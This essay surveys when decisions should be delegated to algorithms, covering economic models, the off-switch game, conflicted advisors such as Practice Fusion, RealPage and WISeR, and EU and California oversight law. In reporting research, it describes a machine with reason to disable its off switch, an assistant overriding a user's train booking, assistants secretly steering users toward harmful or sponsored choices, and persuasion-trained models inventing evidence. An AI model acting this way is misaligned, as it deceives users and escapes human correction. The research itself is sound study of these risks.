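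An officer who knows more should keep control even when the gap is much smaller. If the officer already knew the safe amount to within a $200,000 range, ignoring the algorithm would lead to a loss of only 0.003, but delegating at a gap of 0.1 would still lead to a loss of 0.010.

The argument for delegating is much weaker in yes-or-no decisions. Suppose only the algorithm knows a loan applicant's chance of repaying, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The algorithm's designer wants to approve applicants whose chance is above 0.5, while the loan officer wants to approve only those above 0.7. If the algorithm recommends everyone above 0.5, those applicants have an average chance of 0.75, so the officer approves them all, just as the algorithm would have. An officer with a threshold of 0.8 would instead refuse everyone, because 0.75 is too low, and would prefer that to letting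 the algorithm decide.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points to the same contrast. When the decision is an amount, any difference in objectives gives the decision-maker a reason to override the advice, so advice cannot simply reproduce the result of delegation. The paper also describes an equilibrium in which the decision-maker ignores the advice and the advisor has no reason to learn anything, a risk that delegation avoids. Dessein's result therefore applies more naturally to prices, doses and loan sizes than to bail. It fits the hotel study, where automatic pricing would have reduced losses more than the managers' use of the advice did.

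### Delegating within limits

Dessein finds that a decision-maker who delegates is typically worse off keeping a veto, unless the difference in objectives is extreme. An advisor that expects a veto has a reason to make proposals that will survive it, which brings back some of the distortion that delegation removed. Dessein also finds that the decision-maker sometimes does best by delegating to an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies an intermediary who only filters the advisor's messages. If the intermediary's aims lean the opposite way from the advisor's, filtering can make the advice so much more informative that keeping the decision is better than delegating it, reversing Dessein's conclusion.

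A limit fixed in advance works better than a veto in the loan example. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an AI system that acts for a user whose objective it may not share. The best limit rules out the extreme choices where the system's preferences do the most harm. Here the algorithm prefers smaller loans than the officer does, so the officer would set a minimum. With a gap of 0.1, the best minimum is $200,000, and with a gap of 0.3 it is $600,000. For gaps up to one half, the officer's average loss is d² − 4d³ ÷ 3:

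| Gap | Keep the decision and listen | Let the algorithm decide | Let the algorithm decide above a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

At a gap of 0.3, where full delegation is worse than keeping control, delegation with a minimum is clearly better than either.

Users often do not know the gap. The expected loss from full delegation is then the square of the average gap plus the gap's variance. If the gap is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the expected loss is 0.020, twice the loss with a known gap of 0.1. The best single limit reduces this to about 0.015. Bergemann and colleagues show that letting the system choose from a menu of limits would not reduce the loss further, as long as no possible gap is too large.

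Testing the system before setting the limit can help if more capable systems have objectives closer to the user's. The user can then safely give more freedom to systems that do well, because a weak system cannot fake an ability it lacks, and no system gains by hiding its ability. If more capable systems have objectives further from the user's, the user would want to restrict them more, but they could avoid this by deliberately doing badly on the test. Bergemann and colleagues find that testing is then no better than setting a single limit for all systems.

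*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers a more extreme kind of uncertainty, in which the designer of an AI system does not know whether its objective is to help or harm them. A harmful system can lie, but a report that contradicts what the designer already knows would expose it. The designer can therefore limit the damage by choosing what information the system receives and how much discretion it has.

How many decisions the person hands over also matters. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that someone willing to delegate every possible decision must expect to agree almost completely with the agent's preferences after learning what the agent believes and values. Delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less agreement.

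In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. If she decides alone, she opens it and gets 2 on average. If Bob decides for her, he first learns one value that the box does not contain. With the same objective as Alice, he would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob values whatever is in the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens the box when leaving it closed would be better for Alice, and sometimes does the reverse. His choices earn her 1.92 on average, slightly less than she gets by deciding alone.

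An agent with access to better options can still be worth using. In another example, Alice can reach three boxes, and Bob can reach the same three plus two better ones. If each faces a random box within reach and decides sensibly, Alice averages about 0.67 and Bob 1.9. Alice would gain by delegating even if Bob kept a fee of 1.

### What authority does to effort

So far we have assumed that the person's private information is fixed. In practice, people have to make an effort to gather it, and they may make less effort if an algorithm is likely to make the decision anyway.

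Economists usually start from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions. The hotel managers had the right to set prices, but the pricing company's algorithm had much of the effective control because managers usually copied its price. Aghion and Tirole argue that giving someone more effective control encourages initiative but weakens the control of the person above them.

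*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies this idea to a company with a manager and an AI system. Suppose the manager's favourite project is worth 1 to the manager and 0.9 to the company, while the company's favourite is worth 1 to the company and 0.5 to the manager. Nobody knows at first which project is which, and a blind choice would be worse than doing nothing. The manager finds out with probability e by making an effort that lowers the manager's payoff by e² ÷ 2. The AI finds out with probability 0.2, without effort, and then chooses the company's favourite.

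- **No AI:** the manager makes the full effort and always finds out. The company gets 0.9.
- **The AI has the final say:** the manager's effort matters only in the 80% of cases where the AI finds nothing, so it falls to 0.8. The company gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.78.
- **The manager has the final say:** the AI's choice is now only a fallback, which the manager does not much like. Effort is 0.9, and the company gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.83.

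Both arrangements leave the company worse off than having no AI, even though the AI never makes a mistake. The company would gain from an AI with the final say only if the AI identified the projects at least about 89% of the time. Athey and colleagues describe the risk as people being tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel".

The example assumes that people's effort depends heavily on what the AI can do. If their effort barely changes with the AI's capability, a more capable AI always benefits the company. The model is not based on data, so a hospital or a bank cannot use it to determine which situation it is in.

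Athey and colleagues conclude that when the manager's effort responds strongly, a company may prefer a less reliable AI than it could build. If the manager has the final say, the company may even prefer an "antagonistic" AI, which sometimes recommends projects that the manager particularly dislikes, so that the manager works harder to avoid depending on it. This benefits the company only if the bad recommendations hurt the manager much more than the company. The company would be deliberately making the manager's job worse, and Athey and colleagues assume that the manager never quits in response.

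### A machine that can let a person stop it

Some AI systems act directly unless a person intervenes. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when such a system has a reason to let a person stop it. In their model, the machine's objective is to do what is best for the person, but the machine is uncertain what that is. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

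Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 on average. Switching off is worth 0. If the person always knows whether the action is good, deferring is worth 6 on average, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate of e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth:

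0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

The expected payoff from deferring is more than 2, the payoff from acting, as long as the person's error rate e is under 0.4. This threshold equals the machine's own chance of being wrong if it acts, and the two match at other probabilities too. If the action is good with probability 0.95, deferring is better only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. A machine that was certain would never gain by deferring, and would lose if the person ever made mistakes.

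The argument works only if the person's choice gives information about what is good for them. If the off switch worked at random, a machine would gain nothing by leaving it connected. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not give the toddler an off switch, because it can be fairly sure what it ought to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

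They also study a more realistic person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the machine's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, the gain from deferring is:

gain = variance of the estimate × responsiveness − size of the average × chance of a correction

Responsiveness is how much a small rise in the action's value increases the chance that the person allows it. A correction is a choice by the person that goes against the machine's best guess. More uncertainty about the action's value and a more responsive person both favour deferring to the person. A strong expectation that the action is good or bad favours letting the machine decide.

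A designer cannot simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies will often propose the wrong action, and the loss grows with the number of actions it could propose. An overconfident machine can act when it should defer to the person. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, the machine estimates it at 0.95, and the person errs 20% of the time. The machine acts, which is worth 2, when deferring would be worth 4.

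Later work mostly supports the link between uncertainty and deference. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game in which the action's value is drawn at random and only the person sees it. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person sends a message about their preferences, which the machine uses to estimate the value of acting. The machine never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the machine to leave the switch working.

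In the original game, the machine can learn what the person wants only from the person's choice. A machine with access to a lot of data might be able to learn this in other ways. It might then have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

### Obeying orders that may be mistaken

A machine that receives many orders can learn what a person wants and detect when an order does not fit those wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a machine that obeys every order with one that infers the person's preferences from past orders and then does what seems best for them. Both machines serve the person's interests, but the person sometimes gives a poor order.

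Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible machine obeys every order only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, because always obeying can never improve on the person's own choices. The less rational the person, the more the machine can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants, because their orders are weaker evidence of it.

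These results assume that the machine has a correct model of what people care about. Suppose a travel assistant assumes that its user cares only about price and speed, but the user also wants to avoid flying. The user orders a train ticket that costs more and takes longer than the flight. No preference about price and speed could justify this order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and books the flight.

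In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues varied which considerations the machine's model included. When the model left out some that mattered to the person, the machine disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that obeyed every order. When the model added irrelevant ones, the machine obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient machine. A designer who is unsure what people value should therefore err toward including more considerations.

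Being wrong about how often the person makes mistakes can also cause trouble by changing what the theoretically best machine does. A simpler machine, which acts on the preferences that best explain the orders so far, behaves the same whatever error rate the designer assumes. It is also at least as likely as any other machine of this type to follow the person's first order. Milli and colleagues think these properties could make it a safer choice than the theoretically best machine.

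They also suggest a check for missing considerations. The machine obeys every order for an initial period and records how many of them, each taken alone, fit some set of preferences its model allows. If too many do not fit, the model is probably missing something, and the machine should go on obeying. In the simulations, a check based on the first ten orders improved results when considerations were missing and did not worsen later results when none were missing.

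A bank could use the same check before correcting its loan officers. If no weighting of the facts in the bank's data fits many of an officer's decisions, the officer may well know or value something that the data leave out. The check would miss such a consideration if some weighting of the recorded facts happened to fit the decisions anyway.

### Which assumptions change the answer

| Model | Whose results count | Who has private information | Objectives | Delegation pays when |
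|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Designer | The person | Differ, by a known amount | The person's information can move the posterior across both thresholds |
| Dessein | Decision-maker | The advisor | Differ, by a known amount | The gap is small relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty |
| Athey and colleagues | Company | Whoever discovers the payoffs | Differ between manager and company | Extra effort by the manager outweighs the manager's different aims |
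| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | The person | The person | Shared, but uncertain to the machine | The person errs less often than the machine would |

The models by Xu and Dessein differ most in who holds the private information, and in each model that party should usually decide. In many real cases, both sides have private information. A radiologist knows the patient's history, while the algorithm has learned from far more images than any radiologist will see. Who should decide then depends on which side can more easily pass its information to the other. For example, a form can easily record a cough but not an impression from a phone call.

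The same decision can be right or wrong depending on whose standard is used to judge it. The worker with 60% accurate impressions drops every report with a prediction of 0.6. By the agency's standard, 60% of those decisions are wrong, but all of them are correct by the worker's own standard, which requires a probability of 0.7. These models count the child's or the borrower's interests only as far as the designer or the decision-maker cares about them.

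The off-switch result depends most heavily on a shared objective. Suppose the machine instead serves a company that earns 10 whenever the machine acts, even if the action is bad for the person. Deferring to a person who always judges correctly would earn the company 6 on average, because the person stops the action 40% of the time. The machine therefore has a reason to bypass the person however uncertain it is about what the person wants, and making the person better informed does not remove that reason.

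An organisation can also adjust how much it delegates to the algorithm as it learns. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, Dixon (2026) simulated a system that blends an AI's recommendation with one from an established process and adjusts the AI's share as evidence about its reliability comes in. The system did better than five simpler policies when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but moving straight back toward the established process worked better when the AI was persistently poor. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest learning by trial when to delegate, but warn that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise, because mistakes made while learning then do more harm.

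## Advisors that serve someone else's interest

A designer who earns more from one decision than another has a reason to build advice that favors it. The hotel pricing company exaggerated its recommendations, but it wanted its clients to charge good prices. Court papers and official records describe three other advisors, in medicine, housing and health insurance, whose designers could gain from decisions that hurt patients or tenants.

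### A prescribing alert paid for by an opioid maker

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied doctors with software for keeping patient records. The software also showed clinical decision support alerts, which suggest care while the doctor is seeing a patient. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020) noted that the company supported itself through drug advertising rather than software sales.

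According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the vendor, Practice Fusion, asked an opioid maker for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. Both companies expected the alert to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion promised the opioid maker a good return from the extra prescriptions. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The settlement identifies the opioid maker only as "Pharma Co. X" (Covington, *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe*, 2020). Prosecutors charged that the pain alerts were inconsistent with federal guidelines.

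Practice Fusion admitted to taking kickbacks from the opioid maker, but it did not admit the government's further claims about thirteen other alerts. For those alerts, drug companies allegedly chose which medical guidelines to use, set the criteria for when an alert would appear and sometimes wrote the text. A company with that much control could raise its sales by choosing which patients set off the alert, even if everything the alert said was true.

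According to a Justice Department official, doctors relied on the software for unbiased medical information. They therefore had little reason to discount its alerts. They wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019. The department did not estimate how many they would have written anyway, so the case is much better evidence of the designer's purpose than of the alerts' effect on prescribing.

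The company paid over $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements, which also covered false claims about what its software could do. It had to publish documents about its conduct and get an independent organisation's approval for any sponsored alert before doctors saw it.

### Rent recommendations and "too much empathy"

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents every day. A building's property manager can accept the recommendation, keep the previous day's rent or set a different one. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated the software in 2022, Jeffrey Roper, one of the software's main architects, said that leasing agents were often peers of the people they rented to and hesitated to raise rents. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he recalled, giving this as one reason for moving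 pricing off-site.

Some of this reluctance may have been a mistake even by the agents' own standards. In an early test at a group of Houston townhouses, staff wanted to lower rents because construction had closed the street behind the buildings. The software recommended an increase, and the townhouses rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. This account comes from a consultant who worked on the test, so it may flatter the software. A property manager near Dallas described a less clear case, in which the software recommended steep increases and leasing "slowed down to a crawl". After staff objected, the landlord raised rents more gradually. She thought the staff had been right in some cases and perhaps wrong in others.

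RealPage advertised that its software could help landlords beat the market by 3% to 7%, and clients of its advisory service agreed to judge the service by revenue growth instead of occupancy. Few tenants knew that software influenced their rent. Tenant turnover at Camden, the owner of the Houston townhouses, rose by about 15 percentage points in 2006 after it adopted the software, while its revenue grew by 7.4%.

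In its amended complaint (Federal Register, 2025), the Justice Department alleges that RealPage made its recommendations hard to refuse. A manager could accept many at once, but had to justify each refusal in writing with a reason the model could not account for, such as renovations in the building. Preferring another price was not enough. A RealPage employee reviewed the reasons and took disagreements to the manager's supervisor. Asking for reasons is a good way to learn what a decision-maker knows, but here it also made overriding a recommendation slower and riskier for the manager.

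Landlords could also let the software apply its own recommendations. By default, this setting accepted changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week. RealPage allegedly trained its staff to get reluctant landlords to switch it on with a limit of 0%, which meant it did nothing. The staff then only had to persuade them to raise the limit.

Former employees told ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of recommendations. According to the complaint, landlords set 40% to 50% of rents for new leases within 1% of the recommendation between January 2017 and June 2023, and more than 85% within 5%. These figures do not show how much the software changed rents, because a manager working without it might have chosen a similar price.

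The legal case mainly concerned the software's use of confidential information about competing buildings. According to the Department of Justice, a RealPage executive told one landlord that such data could reveal a chance for "a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". RealPage told ProPublica that it used data legally and prioritized each building's own supply and demand.

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the settlement that the department and RealPage proposed in November 2025. With narrow exceptions, the software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. RealPage may train the software on such data only if they are at least a year old and do not come from active leases. RealPage may not obstruct overrides or reward landlords for accepting recommendations, and each landlord must set its own limits for automatic acceptance.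 A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the terms last for seven years unless the government ends them early.

In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how the terms of the federal deal would stop RealPage from recommending above-market rents. The Justice Department had alleged that the recommendations push up market prices even when landlords reject them. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has told the court that the deal does not end their own claims.

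Tenants sued separately, and Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a federal court approved their settlements in October 2026. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, stated that the court had not decided who was right.

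### Medicare reviewers paid from savings

Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, has traditionally paid for most procedures without requiring advance approval. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes how private technology companies now review requests for more than a dozen procedures and are encouraged to use AI. A human clinician must review every denial.

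The government set and published the objective. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, pays the companies a share of "averted expenditures", the money it would have spent on the care they turned down. CMS says it also adjusts the pay for accuracy and speed, and that a company loses its payment for a denied claim if an appeal succeeds.

Suppose a procedure costs $5,000 and the company's share is 10%. An approval earns the company nothing, while a denial that stands earns it $500. If a wrongful denial has a 20% chance of being reversed on appeal, it is still worth $400 on average. Taking back the payment makes wrongful denials less profitable but never makes them worse for the company than approvals, so the deterrent has to come from the adjustment for accuracy and from other penalties. According to a Q&A on the website of Warren County, New Jersey, inappropriate denials will bring financial penalties,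 so the deterrent depends heavily on how many of them the agency detects.

The clinician's review is a weaker safeguard if the clinician works for the company that profits from the denial. The clinician is also in the same position as the judges and radiologists who saw an algorithm's output before deciding. Measuring the software's influence would require knowing how often clinicians reject the denials it suggests, and how often they would have denied the same requests without it.

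The early records show problems but don't establish their cause. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for records about the programme. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for the group that the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of patient harm. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports 5,944 denials and cites a wait of 83 days. A count of denials doesn't show how many were wrong, and delays can come from bad administration as easily as from the way the companies are paid.

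Federal health officials defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, but doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026). *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July 2026 to keep the programme.

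### Assistants with hidden or sponsored aims

Experiments can measure what these cases leave uncertain, because researchers can give similar people advisors with different objectives. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) randomly assigned 233 participants to one of three AI assistants and asked them to make financial and emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict. One assistant tried to help the user, another secretly aimed to steer the user toward a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

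In the financial decisions, 36% of people with the helpful assistant moved toward harmful options, compared with 62% of those with the second assistant and 60% of those with the third. In the emotional decisions, the shares were 13%, 42% and 42%. The list of tactics had no measurable additional effect, so a designer may need to supply only the aim. The decisions were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money.

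In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants each picked an e-book to receive, using either a conventional search engine or an AI assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants chose a sponsored book 22% of the time, barely more than chance, when the search engine gave those books better placement, and 61% of the time when an assistant promoted them. Most did not notice that the assistant was steering them.

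The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who got one may have lost little. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what language models do when the sponsored option is clearly worse for the user. Most of the models favored the company over the user in at least some situations. In 83% of trials, for example, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The study didn't measure whether people followed the advice, but the e-book experiment suggests that many would have.

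### Training a model to persuade

In these experiments, the researchers told the assistants what to promote. A designer could instead reward a model whenever people adopt the desired view, so that it learns which messages persuade them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes two small language models trained this way. Each played the prosecutor in 1,121 historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A larger model played the juror and stated its probability of conviction after each of three messages. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far that probability rose.

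The researchers then tested the models on 100 other trials, in which the juror's probability started at 0.1. Before training, the two prosecutors raised it by 0.49 and 0.37 on average. After training, both raised it by 0.86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although nobody had told the models to invent evidence. Fabrication also increased when the trained models played a house seller and a nutritionist, roles not used in training.

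Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must report every result, and without that rule a rational judge would ignore the reports. The simulated juror did not ignore them and finished at about 0.96. Wei and colleagues found that, in 8,800 conversations, the tactics most closely associated with conviction included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and pressing the juror to change its mind. Logical argument also worked. The reward did not distinguish honest from dishonest ways of reaching the same result.

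Some of the false claims may have been mistakes. As training went on, the models became worse at identifying their own fabrications, especially when asked while still acting as prosecutor. But training them to identify fabrications almost perfectly barely changed how they argued.

Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions helped at first, but the benefit faded as training continued. Deducting reward for each forbidden tactic cut their number by more than half, but persuasion improved less. Combining both measures with examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model worked best. Even then, misleading tactics were harder to remove than coercive ones.

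The juror was a language model, and people may be harder to fool. The same model also identified the forbidden tactics, so its quirks could have affected both measurements. The result still suggests a risk in training an advisor on how often people follow its advice. If a bank rewarded its algorithm for every loan its officers approved, the training would not favor truthful information about the applicants.

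### Telling people about the conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this remedy with 147 students. Some of them examined jars of coins closely and advised other students, who had to estimate the coins' value after seeing the jars briefly from a distance. In one group, the advisors earned more when the estimates were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimates were high, and only one of those groups disclosed this incentive.

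The average suggestion was about $16 when advisors had an incentive to be accurate, $20 when they had an undisclosed conflict of interest and $24 when the conflict was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions. Their average estimate was about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was undisclosed, and they earned less.

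Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. People who have given a warning may feel freer to exaggerate, and they may also exaggerate because they expect others to trust their advice less. The first explanation doesn't apply to an algorithm, which has no conscience, but the second could apply to one that learns from results. In the Old Bailey experiment, the trained model used false information in 73% of trials when the juror began undecided and in nearly all trials when the juror began doubtful of the defendant's guilt. This evidence is only suggestive, because the juror had no warning about the prosecutor. But if a warning also made users harder to persuade, further training on their reactions could lead an advisor to use more false information.

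Newer studies with AI advisors give little reason to rely on sponsorship labels. In the e-book experiment, marking the promoted books as "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce how often people chose them. Tang and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 people use a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers. People had trouble noticing the advertisements and rated the unlabelled answers favourably, but found the practice manipulative and less trustworthy once they learned of it. Disclosure can therefore change people's opinion of an advisor without much changing their choices.

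A label also leaves out the information users need to correct for the advisor's bias. The loan officer who knows that the bank subtracts $100,000 from every figure can add it back. A reader who sees "Sponsored" learns that someone paid, but not which book the assistant would otherwise have recommended. The assistant could show that book next to the sponsored one, but someone would then have to check that the unsponsored recommendation was honest.

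Disclosure can do more good by changing how the designer behaves. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisors tended to avoid conflicts of interest when they had the choice and would have to disclose any they accepted. Practice Fusion would have found its alert much harder to sell if the screen had named the opioid maker's marketing department. Disclosure does not have this effect when the conflict is part of the programme. WISeR's payment method is public, but a patient in one of the six states cannot switch to a reviewer paid a flat fee.

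### When "correcting a bias" is the right description

A designer with something to sell can nearly always find a bias that the product would correct. The designer might claim that leasing agents are too soft, that doctors leave pain untreated, or that patients receive unnecessary procedures, and each claim may be true of some people. The Houston staff who expected the closed street to keep tenants away appear to have made a real forecasting error, and if they wanted the best rent they could get, the software corrected it.

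An agent who empathises with a tenant may know that the tenant would pay $100 more and still prefer not to ask. That agent has a different aim from the landlord, like the loan officer who deliberately favours one neighbourhood. Software that overcomes the agent's reluctance changes the objective that the rent decision serves.

A decision may also be an error only if other people change their behaviour. Suppose a building rents all 100 of its apartments at $1,500, earning $150,000 a month. If it alone raises the rent to $1,600, ten tenants move to the building next door and its income falls to $144,000. If both buildings raise their rents, each loses only three tenants and its income rises to $155,200. A manager is therefore right to refuse the increase as long as the neighbour sets its rent independently. Software that recommends $1,600 to both managers replaces competition with coordination,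 and their earlier caution looks like a bias only after both rents have risen.

Advice that corrects errors in only one direction can be a sign that the advisor serves someone else's interest. The Justice Department alleged that RealPage's software would not recommend rents below a floor based on competitors' prices, but could recommend rents above the matching ceiling. A tool meant only to fix mispricing would not need that difference, and the proposed settlement requires the two limits to work symmetrically. One-sided advice can still be honest when people err mostly in one direction. If doctors in the WISeR states request many useless procedures, an accurate reviewer will deny many requests.

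An auditor can tell the two apart by checking the advice against a standard the designer does not control. For WISeR, independent clinicians paid a fixed fee could judge a random sample of requests without seeing the company's decisions. If they approved many of the requests the company denied, and denied few of those it approved, the company would be saving money by refusing necessary care.

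## Laws that reserve the final decision for a person

Many laws, such as Medicare's rule that a clinician must review every denial, require human oversight of algorithms that affect people. Some require a person to make the decision, while others require only that a person be able to stop the algorithm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, splits the role of designer in two. The provider develops the system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it, such as a bank that buys a credit-scoring tool. The oversight rule, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include many tools for lending, hiring, policing and the courts. The provider must build such a system so that the people who oversee it can:

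- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation
- stop the system safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must usually also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

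Article 14 does not require a person to make, or even look at, each decision. An overseer who could override every recommendation but never does might satisfy its wording. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But this does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

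Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, found no explanation for this choice in the Act's legislative history. They also argue that the way the Act divides responsibility does not match the causes of automation bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the bank decides how much time its officers have for each application.

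Much of the evidence from courts and hospitals also points to under-reliance, with bail judges and radiologists often giving an algorithm too little weight. Warning such people about over-reliance could make them worse at using a good advisor. Similarly, people who learned that an AI overstated its confidence rejected more of its correct advice.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as many medical devices. EU legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and late preparations in the member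 states.

Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A private bank that installs a credit-scoring tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore never have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a related duty. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

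### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

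Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the decisions.

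In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score was itself an automated decision because it played a "determining role" in whether a bank would lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges also reasoned that, under a narrower reading, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring because it was not making the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score worked. Under the ruling, such scoring is unlawful unless one of the legal exceptions applies.

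The outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks use the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). That finding can be hard to interpret. If a bank's officers refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores, they may be copying the score, or they may have read the files and reached the same conclusion in most cases. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when a bank scores its own applicants, since part of the reasoning concerned the gap that arises when a separate company produces the score.

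The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 in a second package of amendments, separate from the Omnibus on AI. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objects that the proposal moves away from a general ban and would make automated decisions easier. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported that a draft compromise among national governments appeared to drop the change (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The Council of the EU announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Article 22 remains in force as written unless the Council and Parliament agree to change it.

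### Medical necessity in California

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers software that health insurers use to help judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide whether care is necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it.

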